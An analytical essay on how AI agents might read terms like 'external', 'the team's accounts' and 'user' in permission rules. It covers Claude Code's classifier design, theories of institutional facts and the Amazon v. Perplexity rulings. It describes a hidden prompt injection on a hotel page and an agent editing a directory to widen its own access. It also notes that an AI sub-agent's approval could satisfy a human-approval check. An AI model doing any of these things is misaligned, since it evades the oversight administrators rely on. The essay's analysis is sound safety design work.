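The default boundary is deliberately narrow because a mistaken block means the agent has to try again or the administrator has to add a line of text, whereas data sent to the wrong place can't be reliably recovered. Anthropic suggests that organizations first list their own repositories and key services, which removes the most common mistaken blocks, and add the rest as further blocks occur.

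The design also controls who can change what counts as external. The classifier reads the list from settings that belong to the user or the organization and ignores any list in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own rules. It trusts only the remotes that existed when the session began, so any remote the agent adds later stays external. Fixing the reference point before the agent starts work limits the problem that arose with outside machines and the company network.

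A resource's being inside the boundary does not permit every action on it. For example, an agent may send data to a bucket on the list, but the entry does not cover deleting the bucket's contents or using its credentials.

### Which reference point an author might mean

The administrator who wrote the example rule might have meant external to the agent's machine, to the project, to the company as a legal entity, or to the group of people entitled to see the records. The table shows whether each of four possible destinations would count as external under each reference point.

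| Where the customer records would go | Outside the machine? | Outside the project? | Outside the company? | Outside the group entitled to see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another project's folder on the same laptop, which only the record-keeping team can open | No | Yes | No | No |
| The project's public code repository, which the company owns | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An employee in another department who has no right to see the records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
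| An outside auditor whom the company has hired to check the records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two of these reference points, at least one destination is external to one but not the other. The machine is probably the least likely of them, since the rule is about sending records to parties, not copying files. The other three are reasonable.

The auditor is the hardest case. Companies call auditors external because they hire them for their independence, so the rule seems to cover them by name. But auditors can't check records without seeing them. An administrator worried about leaks to competitors would be annoyed if the agent stopped to ask about every file the auditor requested, while one who wanted a person to review anything that left the company would want the agent to ask.

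The third reference point, the company, can be ambiguous when there is a subsidiary. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity that can sign contracts with its parent company, yet the group's published accounts usually treat the two as a single business. "The company" in a rule might therefore mean either the parent or the whole group. If the parent sells the subsidiary, the subsidiary's staff are then external on both readings, even though their desks, computers and email addresses may all stay the same.

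Anthropic had to deal with similar differences in auto mode. A company's public repository belongs to the company, but anyone can read it, so Anthropic has the classifier treat text that an agent posts there as outbound and block sensitive details unless the user has authorized sharing them with that recipient. A private repository is an acceptable place for confidential business material, but not for passwords or people's personal data.

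An organization can also name the audiences who may receive data from each sensitive location. The reference point then varies with the data, so an auditor could be inside the boundary for customer invoices but outside it for staff medical records. A single list of trusted places can't express that. A rule that uses "external" once for all data can express it only if the reader supplies a different reference point for each kind of data.

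An administrator who writes "external" may have more than one reference point in mind. A standard objection to theories that a speaker's intention determines what a word refers to is that speakers often have several intentions, which can conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who says "he" may intend to refer to Joe, to the man she sees and to the man she is pointing at, wrongly believing they are all the same person. Similarly, the administrator may intend "external" to cover both people outside the company and people with no right to see the records, without noticing that these groups differ.

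Alternatively, the rule's author may never have chosen one meaning of "external parties", as with the readings of "network". King (2024), in *Précis of felicitous underspecification*, recalls surfing with a friend and noticing a loose group of surfers getting incredible rides. King said "Those guys are good", and the friend accepted this, although nothing in the situation determined exactly which surfers belonged to the group. King argues that such a phrase has a range of candidate meanings and that people often use it properly without choosing one. If the rule's author used "external parties" in this way, the agent has no earlier decision to discover when the first auditor arrives, and the author has to make one.

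### Whether an agent could infer the reference point

People usually infer the point of reference without being told. A new employee who reads "don't send this to anyone external" rarely asks "external to what?", and an agent far more capable than people should usually do at least as well. In the example rule, the earlier phrase "the company network" suggests that the company is the reference point. Custom also helps, since many email systems label any message from outside the company's domain "external".

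What the agent needs is evidence that distinguishes one candidate from another. Let $r_1$ be the company, $r_2$ the group entitled to see the records, and $E$ the author's past decisions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid E)}{P(r_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid r_1)}{P(E \mid r_2)} \times \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}$$

Suppose the agent initially thinks $r_1$ is three times as likely as $r_2$. It reads 10,000 past decisions, all about either complete strangers or colleagues who work with the records. Both reference points classify these people in the same way, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds are still three to one. The agent then finds that the administrator once had a colleague send records to the auditor without seeking approval. If this had a 90% chance of happening under $r_2$ and a 5% chance of happening by oversight under $r_1$, the odds become six to one in favour of $r_2$. A more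 capable agent would be better at finding such a case in a large archive, provided one had arisen.

Claude Code already makes inferences of this kind in a limited way. On request, it drafts the list of trusted places from the project's files and from the addresses and buckets in commands the agent ran recently. These are good evidence of what a team uses but weaker evidence of what it considers internal, because a supplier's bucket that the team uses every day would look much like the team's own. The draft takes effect only if the user accepts it, so the user decides where the boundary is.

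An agent can also guess wrongly when the context makes one candidate stand out. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. What "my" refers to depends on context, much like "external", and the similar name was poor evidence of which job the user meant.

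Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, found the same weakness in older models. They asked four models what "here" and other indexicals referred to in short stories. In sentences without quotation marks, "here" should refer to the place where the narrator is speaking, whatever the story suggests. The models' answers followed the story's hints almost completely, so their accuracy was above 96% when the hints pointed to the correct answer and below 2% when they pointed elsewhere. In one illustration, a speaker in Los Angeles says "here" and a model recommends Central Park and the Statue of Liberty. The models in that study are now far out of date, and current ones may well avoid this mistake, but even a more capable model depends on the context to indicate what the speaker meant.

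A web page's claim to be an internal company service shows what its author wants readers to believe, but may show nothing about what the administrator meant. Anthropic keeps the contents of files and web pages out of the requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in them can't directly steer the classifier's decisions. An agent that infers a reference point from everything it reads would need another way to give the administrator's words more weight.

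When the inference succeeds, the agent has learned something about the rule's author. Imagine two companies with identical machines, staff, contracts and auditors, whose administrators wrote the same rule. One administrator used "external" to mean anyone outside the company, and the other used it to mean anyone with no right to see the records. A good agent would ask before sending records to the auditor at the first company but not at the second. It would use the same concept of externality at both, and its behaviour would differ only because it had learned different things about the two administrators. So an agent can apply "external" correctly without having learned where a natural boundary lies, and it may misapply the word even if it fully understands the relation.

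Shared concepts still matter for the reference points themselves. If the agent's world model tracks who can read a message but not who has a right to read it, the agent can't conclude that the administrator meant the people entitled to see the records, however much evidence it has about the administrator.

Whoever writes the rule can remove much of the uncertainty by stating the point of reference explicitly. The rule could forbid the agent to send customer records to anyone not on the company's list of people entitled to see them. This version does not need the word "external", and the auditor is no longer a hard case, because the auditor is either on the list or not. The agent then has to find the current list and confirm that the recipient is the person listed.

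## How an "account" exists through records and recognition

An account, like the list of people entitled to see the customer records, exists because somebody keeps a record. A computer account is an entry that ties an identifier, usually a login name, to a way of proving identity and to the actions the system will let the holder take. A bank account is an entry that ties a number to a customer and a balance. The balance is a debt that the bank must pay when the customer asks. If the customer overdraws the account, the customer owes the bank.

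The example rule lets the agent act through "the team's accounts", and only part of that phrase is physically grounded. Whether a name and password open a system is a fact about a machine, which an agent can check by logging in. But logging in doesn't show whether the account is the team's. The login of someone who left last month may still work because nobody has disabled it, but the company would not accept that this makes it the former employee's account. An agent that knew only what each login could do would not know whose account it was.

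### Searle's formula and the missing object

The philosopher John Searle has the best-known theory of what else an account needs. Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, debate the theory, which Searle had set out in a 1995 book of the same name. It separates brute facts, which can hold without any human institutions, from institutional facts, which cannot. The existence of the planet Earth is a brute fact, and the existence of Utah is an institutional one. Searle describes institutional facts with a formula:

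$$X \text{ counts as } Y \text{ in context } C$$

Certain printed pieces of paper ($X$) count as money ($Y$) in the United States ($C$). The status $Y$ brings rights and obligations, which Searle calls deontic powers. People can buy things and settle debts with the paper because they collectively accept it as money. Paper and ink alone could not provide these powers.

Searle illustrates this with a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall keeps people out because it is hard to cross. It then decays until only a line of stones is left, which anyone could step over. The line still keeps people out, but only because the tribe and its neighbours accept it as the boundary.

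Hindriks, in *The Social Ontology of Money*, finds two rules in the formula. A base rule sets the conditions a thing must meet to qualify, such as the kind of paper a banknote must be printed on, and a status rule sets the powers that come with qualifying. Base rules for accounts vary a great deal. For example, one company keeps its logins in a central directory and another keeps them in a spreadsheet. The status rule is much the same everywhere: the holder may do certain things, and others may not do them in the holder's name. An agent could therefore learn the status rule from almost any organization but would have to look up each organization's base rule.

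Barry Smith's main objection to the formula is that some institutional facts have no $X$. Searle had written that money always needs some physical form, even if it is only "a blip on a computer disk". Smith replied that nobody can buy anything with the blip. It represents money in the account, much as an IOU records a debt without being the debt. Some debts have no written record, and Smith thinks it would be wrong to say that they consist of traces in people's brains, or that erasing those traces would erase the debts. *John Searle* (2003), an overview of Searle's work, calls statuses with no underlying physical object, such as the balance of a computerized bank account, "free-standing Y terms".

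Smith also imagines that a family called Lucca acquired a Dutch painting about 100 years ago, in a room in Amsterdam with four people present. The painting turns up in the family's cellars in Genoa 90 years later. After a ten-year investigation, the Luccas receive documents establishing that they own it. If they own the painting now, they also owned it during the decades when no document recorded this.

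Searle responded that he meant the formula as a mnemonic, not a definition. According to Hindriks, Searle also conceded that electronic money has no object on which people impose the status. Hindriks finds this concession mysterious because it leaves unexplained how such money can have effects. He considers one solution, that such money is a property of a person, namely a certain power to buy things, rather than an object.

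If a bank's software deletes a customer's database row by mistake, the bank still owes the money, and restoring the row from a backup doesn't create a second debt. An agent that equated an account with its row would get both points wrong. But records matter more for some institutions than for others. Smith (2012), in *How to Do Things with Documents*, develops the economist Hernando de Soto's claim that many social entities exist because paper or digital documents support them. A painting can change owners without paperwork, but a login needs an entry somewhere, because otherwise the holder has nothing to log in to.

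### Rules that people have reason to follow

A rival theory emphasizes what people do more than what they accept. According to Hindriks, the philosopher Francesco Guala sees institutions as rules that people are motivated to follow, with that motivation depending on what they expect from one another.

Suppose a baker can exchange a loaf for a shell. The shell is useless in itself, but if the next trader accepts it, it will buy something worth one and a half loaves to the baker. If $p$ is the chance that the next trader accepts it, the exchange is worthwhile when

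$$1.5\,p > 1$$

or when $p$ is above two thirds. Everyone else in the village faces a similar choice. If they all expect shells to be accepted, they all accept them, and if they all expect refusal, they all refuse. Either pattern can last, and no examination of the shells would show which one the village had settled into.

The two theories differ on whether a currency is still money after it loses its value through hyperinflation and people start to pay with something else. The government still declares the old notes to be money, and most people would still call them that. On Guala's view, they have stopped being money because they no longer do what money does, and a declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient to make something money.

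J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan Du Plessis go further and try to do without collective acceptance. According to Hindriks, they propose that an institutional object is simply something that people have incentives to treat in a certain way. They compare money to chess. Players with perfect memories would not need a board, and traders with perfect memories would not need coins or ledgers, so coins and ledgers only record an abstract position. Hindriks objects that abstract objects cannot cause anything, whereas money can.

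These theories differ over what an agent has to learn. If Guala or Smit and colleagues are right, an agent could find out what an account is by working out what people do and how they benefit from it, which a good predictor would do anyway. If Searle is right, the agent also has to know what obligations people accept toward one another. For example, everyone on a team might share a login against company policy. The login works as the team's account in practice, and each member has a reason to treat it as one, but the company does not recognize it. Someone who told the agent to use "the team's accounts" might have meant to include this login or might be alarmed to hear that it existed.

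### Whether old money is still money

In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) tested which of these ideas people rely on when they classify things for themselves. They ran four studies with online participants, using money as their example of an institution.

In the first study, 195 people read about "post-America", a society living in the ruins of the United States after a viral outbreak. Its central bank and treasury are gone, and people trade with either cigarettes or shells. Participants saw a picture of each object and rated the statement "This is money" from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). The objects scored an average of 4.48 when people in the story used them for trade and 1.62 when they did not.

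The old dollar bills received an average rating of 3.75, close to the midpoint of 3.5, but few participants were undecided. About 37% gave the highest rating and 28% the lowest. Participants understood the story, since they gave an average rating of only 1.57 to the statement that the bills counted as money in post-America. Many thought the bills were still money even though they no longer counted as money there.

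Familiarity with dollars might explain this, so the second study gave 206 people a story about an imaginary island whose money was called "kayan". The islanders first traded with X-shaped metal objects and later switched to shells. The metal objects averaged 3.68 and the shells 4.32, nearly the same pattern as in the first study. Across the two studies, roughly 40% of participants went only by what society currently used, 25% only by what the object was made for, and 30% by both. Neither economics education nor any other personal characteristic the researchers measured predicted the answers.

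The third study separated recognition from use. In it, 198 people rated eight objects, which varied in whether someone had made them to be money, whether people used them to pay, and whether the community and the government recognized them as a means of payment. One object was a 500-dollar bill that shows William McKinley and is now found only in museums. The table shows the ratings for objects with one or two of the three properties.

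| Made to be money? | Used to pay? | Recognized as money? | Average rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 3.07 |
| No | Yes | No | 3.17 |
| No | No | Yes | 3.86 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.17 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5.09 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5.15 |

Recognition raised the ratings most, by about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for use and 1.1 for original purpose. It was also the only property that put an object above the midpoint by itself. But for 42% of participants, unlike the other 58%, being used to pay was enough to make something money. This split is close to the disagreement between Guala and Searle.

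In the fourth study, one group listed properties of money and two other groups judged them. People mentioned physical properties, such as being green or made of paper, more often than social ones, such as being a medium of exchange, but they considered the social properties more central to what money is. They mostly explained the social properties by the community's current rules and practices, and the physical properties by what the makers had decided.

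The results do not show which theory of money is correct. If Searle is right, people's shared judgements help to make something money, so a survey of those judgements is direct evidence of what money is. On Guala's view, money could work well even if most people misunderstood it. The wording may also explain part of the split over old bills, since "This is money" next to a picture of a banknote could mean that the picture shows a banknote. The studies asked about money, and people may think about accounts differently.

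They do suggest that an author's intended meaning may be unsettled in some cases. Suppose the agent has to report how many accounts the team has, and the company disabled one of the team's logins last year but left it in the directory. Some administrators would count the disabled login because someone created it as a team account, and others would leave it out because nobody can use it. If people are as divided about old accounts as they are about old banknotes, a more capable agent could predict the split accurately and still not know which answer this administrator wanted.

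### Predicting a classification and changing it

One argument about institutional concepts begins with an observer that can watch Earth but cannot affect it. The observer would find the concept of a tree useful because, after recognizing a trunk and leaves, it could predict roots and cell walls it had not seen. The concept of Christmas would also be useful, because it would let the observer predict what people in many countries do about once a year. An observer that only makes predictions can treat trees and Christmas alike, as patterns in plants and in human behaviour.

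If people lost both concepts, only the observer's predictions about Christmas would start to fail. Adulthood lies between the two. Bodies mature whatever people think, but to predict whether someone can sign a contract, the observer should ask whether society treats that person as an adult. Age is usually a good guide, though in some places a court can declare a minor legally independent. Shops, employers and courts act on society's classification, so it helps bring about the behaviour it predicts.

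Judea Pearl's notation for interventions makes the contrast precise. $P(A \mid \text{do}(B))$ is the probability of $A$ if someone steps in and makes $B$ the case, as opposed to merely observing it. If a botanist relabels an oak as a shrub in a catalogue, its roots are unaffected:

$$P(\text{roots} \mid \text{do}(\text{label} = \text{shrub})) = P(\text{roots})$$

But if someone changes the name on a bank account to Clara's, the bank becomes more likely to pay Clara:

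$$P(\text{bank pays Clara} \mid \text{do}(\text{name} = \text{Clara})) > P(\text{bank pays Clara})$$

So Clara could gain by having the name changed, and the present holder has a reason to resist. Whenever other people's decisions depend on a classification, agents that share it can benefit from fighting over it.

The same is true outside institutions. If the law protects trees but not shrubs, a developer can gain from having an oak relabelled as a shrub. People would have even more to argue about if they could easily reshape plants into borderline cases. A concept is more vulnerable the more easily someone can change whatever the classification rests on, and the more other people's behaviour depends on the result. An account is an extreme case on both counts, since a few keystrokes can alter an entry that determines who gets paid or who can read a database.

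An office agent may also be able to create logins or edit the company directory as part of its work. Suppose it needs a system that only the finance department's account can reach, but its rule lets it act only through its own team's accounts. It would then benefit if the directory listed the finance account under its team. To predict which logins the support staff will honour, the agent has to know which entries they check, so it would also know which entry to change. A better understanding of the concept of an account would make that change easier.

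### Two records of one owner

Copies of a record can make an institutional fact a natural latent. A small calculation, original to this report and using invented error rates, shows how much this depends on nobody tampering with the copies.

Suppose an account belongs to either Clara or David, with equal probability, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the owner, $O$. The company keeps a login directory, $R_1$, and a personnel file, $R_2$. Each names the wrong person once in 1,000 accounts, and the two make their mistakes independently. If you already know who the owner is, neither record tells you anything more about the other, so ownership meets the mediation condition exactly. For redundancy, the uncertainty that remains after reading one record is

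$$H(O \mid R_1) = -0.001 \log_2 0.001 - 0.999 \log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

The result for $R_2$ is the same. Ownership is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the two records. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any other variable that fully explains how the records are related must determine the owner to within about 0.023 bits, the sum of the two errors. An agent with a very different way of thinking could still work out whose account it was if it made the same predictions about the records.

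Now suppose that someone overwrites a fifth of the directory's entries, choosing Clara or David at random each time. Half of the new entries will be right by luck. The directory's error rate becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1008$$

or about one account in ten. An agent that reads an entry without knowing whether it has been overwritten is left with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty out of the original one bit. The theorem now guarantees only that another agent's variable determines the owner to within about 0.48 bits.

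That weaker guarantee is realistic, because an agent could use the directory as its latent variable, just as Bob could use one of his observations. The agent would satisfy the theorem's assumption about mediation but still be wrong about one owner in ten. A log showing which entries someone had overwritten would reduce the uncertainty considerably, to about 0.21 bits, nearly all of it about the overwritten accounts.

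If the same person instead puts identical random names into both records, the two agree almost perfectly. Either record then determines the name on file to within about 0.01 bits, but both together still leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original owner. The natural latent over the records is now the registered owner, not the rightful one. An agent that formed its concept of ownership from these two records alone would have no sign that anything was wrong without other evidence, such as an old contract or a complaint from Clara.

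Many companies fill one system automatically from another, so their records are often not independent. A single mistake can appear in both systems, and several copies provide less protection than their number suggests.

As long as an institution runs undisturbed, an agent that has to predict who can use which account has good reason to develop the concept of an account, and its concept should apply to the same things as the human concept in nearly every case. The argument weakens once anyone, including the agent, can rewrite the records.

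### Which record has authority

Suppose the directory lists David as an account's owner and the personnel file lists Clara. Before the tampering, the two records would differ for roughly one account in 500, and each would be equally likely to be right. After someone has overwritten a fifth of the directory, they differ for about one account in ten, and the personnel file lists the original owner in about 99% of those cases. An agent that knew these rates would normally trust the file.

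But the original owner may not be the present one. Suppose Clara transferred the account to David yesterday. If transfers take effect under company policy when the directory changes, David owns the account and the file is out of date. If a transfer instead requires a signed form that nobody has filed, Clara still owns it. The records could look identical in both cases. The agent needs to know which record the company treats as decisive, and it can't learn this from the error rates.

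Smith raises a version of this problem for Searle's formula, under which something counts as $Y$ in a context. The formula doesn't cover what to do when contexts conflict. In one of Smith's cases, a forger floods Albania with fake dollar bills. The bills count as dollars there, but an American bank would reject them, and the bank's verdict has priority. In another, India and China claim the same stretch of land, and neither side's view has priority. Smith says the land might then rightfully belong to neither country. In such a case, there would be no single correct record for an agent to find.

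The Berlin Wall shows how observed behaviour can point to the wrong answer. In almost every practical context, people treated the wall as the border between West Berlin and East Germany, but Smith notes that the border recognized by the responsible authorities, including East Germany's own, lay some metres away. An observer that inferred the border from people's movements would have put it at the wall. This would have helped predict where people stopped walking, but not decide a legal claim to the ground in between. As with the annulled marriage, a more capable observer could predict both answers but would still have to find out whose answer the person asking wanted.

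The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) distinguishes the conditions for belonging to a social category from what establishes those conditions. Two clerks who agree that the directory is authoritative can still disagree about what it contains, and checking it again will probably settle the matter. If one of them thinks the personnel file is authoritative instead, checking either record again won't help, because they disagree about what gives a record its authority. The third study by Guala and colleagues cannot show how people resolve this second kind of disagreement, because in every story the community and the government either both recognized an object as money or both did not.

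Courts sometimes have to decide such questions. *Social Ontology* (Epstein, 2025) uses one case to introduce the nature of property. The Meriam people had lived on Mer Island since before the British colonized Australia. The state of Queensland argued that native title to the land had never existed and that, if it had, later legislation had removed it. In 1992, in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia considered the islanders' long history of building on the coast and their customs about who was to live where. It ruled that native title could exist.

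Epstein points out that this leaves open whose conception of law should set the conditions for owning land. The court looked for a settled system of law and land tenure, and British common law might not have recognized Meriam practices as one. Epstein asks whether it would then have been right to deny the islanders title. Even a perfect forecast of the court's decision would not have shown whether the court was using the right test. Searle responded similarly to Smith's cases of conflict. According to the abstract of their exchange, he thinks some of these problems need a legal or political solution, and that analysing what social reality consists of will not solve them.

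Inside a company, the authority to decide is usually easier to find. An administrator can write "accounts that the directory lists under this team" instead of "the team's accounts", so the agent knows which record to check. This does not settle whose permission governs each account. The new wording also gives more power to whoever edits the directory, because adding an entry now widens what the agent may do. If the agent can edit the directory too, it could bring any account in the company under the rule.

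## Who counts as the "user"

The example rule lets customer records leave the company if "a user" approves. An agent could know which accounts the team has and who owns each one, and still not know whose approval would satisfy the rule. People use "user" for at least four different things:

- the human at the keyboard, who types the message
- the identifier that is logged in when the message arrives
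- the account holder, to whom the company has assigned that identifier
- whoever occupies the user's role in a conversation, meaning the party whose messages the agent is supposed to act on

When employees work at their own desks under their own names, all four lead to the same person. The table gives some situations in which they don't.

| Situation | Human at the keyboard | Logged-in identifier | Account holder | Occupant of the user's role |
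|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor types "approved" on a laptop that an employee left unlocked | The visitor | The employee's login | The employee | The visitor |
| An assistant types "approved" under a manager's login, because the manager asked | The assistant | The manager's login | The manager | The assistant |
| Someone on the team types "approved" under a login that everyone shares | That team member | The team's login | The team | That team member |
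| A scheduled program sends the agent a task every night | Nobody | The program's login | Whoever is responsible for the program | The program |
| Another AI agent sets the task and approves the result | Nobody | The other agent's login | The company | The other agent |

An administrator would not want the visitor's approval to count, but would probably accept the assistant's. Yet the first two rows have the same pattern, because in both, someone types under another person's login. The difference is that the manager asked the assistant to do it, and none of the four columns records this.

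An agent usually receives a login and some text. It can't see who is typing, so it has the least evidence about the person at the keyboard, the only candidate for "user" defined by a physical fact. A far more capable agent might notice that the visitor writes differently from the employee. This would help it work out who typed the approval, but not whether an approval from the assistant is good enough.

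No person is at the keyboard in the last two rows. Goguen and Meseguer allowed their "users" to be programs, and NIST's glossary also counts a process that acts on a person's behalf. This broad definition suits someone who manages logins, because programs need access to systems too. But whoever wrote the example rule probably required a user's approval so that a person would look at the records before they were sent out, and a program's approval would defeat that purpose.

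### The user as a role in a conversation

AI companies have had to define "user" for their own models. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave. It defines users as individuals or agents who interact with Claude outside the system prompt and whose instructions Claude should give weight to. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually from a business that has built a product on Claude. The constitution calls that business the operator. Under the constitution, whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. A developer who builds an app and tests it is both, and another AI system can be either.

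OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, uses "user" as a label for messages. Other labels include "system", "developer" and "tool", and a message's label helps determine how much authority it has. In the 2025 versions, a user message is either input from an end user or a catch-all for other data that the model should receive, so it doesn't have to come from a person.

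Both companies define the user as a role, and neither requires its occupant to be human. This is probably the only kind of definition a model could apply in practice, since it can't check whether a human is at the other end of a connection. A mind unlike ours could also easily use this definition, because any agent that receives instructions from several sources has to keep track of which source each one came from. Like "external", the role is relational, because the user in one agent's conversation may be a bystander in another's.

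However, the agent still has to tell the sources apart. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Suppose someone asks an agent to find the cheapest room at a hotel, and the hotel's page contains a hidden first-person sentence saying that the writer has changed their mind and wants a big suite. Even with the right concept of "user", the model might mistake this sentence for a message from the person it is working for. The hotel would still not be the user under either company's definition, because both companies tell their models to treat text from web pages as information and not as instructions.

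An agent can also be a user. If it starts a second agent and gives it a task, it becomes the second agent's user under the constitution's definition. Suppose the second agent works under the example rule and asks for approval to send customer records to an outside party. If the first agent approves, the rule's wording is satisfied even though no person has seen the request. The definition works well for deciding whose requests to answer, but it can fail badly when a safeguard relies on the user being human.

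### How Comet shops on Amazon

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, US federal courts had to decide whether the customer or the AI agent's maker was accessing an online shop when the customer sent the agent there.

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the Assistant works, as the appeals court understood it. Suppose a customer asks it to buy a kettle on Amazon:

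1. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular kettle.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser contacts Amazon for the next page.

An AI agent that shares a browser's passwords and cookies (the stored data that keep a person logged in) can buy things through the customer's own account. Educated Guesswork describes an agent that shares all of this data as "basically the user", and one that shares none of it as effectively running on an unconnected machine.

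Perplexity defended this arrangement as a matter of principle. In a statement that SNEOS (2025) reproduced, the company wrote that the Assistant visits a website with "your credentials, your permissions, and your rights", and that an AI assistant must be indistinguishable from the person it works for.

Amazon wanted to distinguish AI agents from human shoppers. Its terms of service require agents to identify themselves, for example through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the type of browser to a website. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so its visits looked like those of a person shopping with Chrome. Educated Guesswork points out that browsers have often sent inaccurate strings, because some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognize. Chrome's string also includes the names Mozilla and Safari. "User agent" is an old technical term for a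 browser, and many people who build browsers take it to mean that the software should serve the person using it, not the website.

The two companies also disagreed about what the customer wanted. In a letter telling Perplexity to stop, Amazon (2025) argued that its store uses information such as reviews and shopping history to help customers find suitable products, and that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method. Perplexity replied in court that Amazon's real concern was that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Both arguments assume that a customer who sends the Assistant doesn't look at the pages as Amazon intended, so the person who wants the kettle is no longer the one reading the page.

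### The March 2026 injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. After the release, Amazon sent the letter and tried to block the Assistant technically. When neither worked, it sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers, lacked authorization or exceeded it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

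On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She wrote that there was strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*). On this view, a third party needs permission from both the customer and the company to enter an account, and the customer cannot give the company's permission. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there.

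There was a precedent for requiring permission from both the user and the platform. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a company whose customers had shared their Facebook passwords with it. The court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that any access after the company received a letter telling it to stop was unauthorized. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse entry even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

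Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction in mid-March, before it could take effect. The appeal judges heard arguments in June and, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, questioned whether the AI agents or their users "accessed" the site. The safe-deposit box can illustrate either answer. If Perplexity is like the friend who borrows the key, it needs the bank's permission. But suppose the owner goes to the bank herself and telephones an adviser, who tells her which papers to take out. The bank might dislike the adviser, but nobody would normally say that the adviser had entered the bank. Perplexity's servers are like the adviser in that they receive pictures from inside the customer's account and send back instructions, but the Assistant then clicks the buttons, which makes it more like the friend who borrows the key.

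### The appeals court's answer

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which described "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder. Smith then considered who had entered Amazon's computer system.

The court first found that only the customer's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never do. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that this distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, where the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a customer's machine.

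The court also rejected the idea that Perplexity had entered by using the Assistant as its tool, reasoning that the customer was the one using it. Nor could the Assistant itself have accessed anything, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean persons. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's conclusion: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

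The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits, so the court also supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve an ambiguity in a criminal law against liability. It worried that a ruling for Amazon could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity enter without authorization. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court thought Congress unlikely to have wanted this.

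The court concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whose authorization Perplexity would have required. The decision therefore did not establish that a customer's permission is enough. The customer, who did access the computers, has an Amazon account.

The court also limited its ruling to whether Amazon was likely to succeed under the two hacking laws, on the evidence available at that stage. It left open claims under other kinds of law, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley also notes that the answer might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact a website directly.

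This last limit could matter a great deal because AI companies increasingly run agents on their own servers instead of the customer's computer. A customer could ask such an agent for the same kettle, from the same account, and notice no difference. But the AI company's server would contact Amazon, so a court that followed the August reasoning might find that the company had accessed the site.

### What happened after the appeal

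Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, filed a brief in support. The group argued that the judges had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, and that the decision left companies unsure when they were responsible for what their agents do (summarized in MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

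Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the previous evening. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin says both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. A contract claim is compatible with the August ruling because Amazon can make it even if only the customer entered the store.

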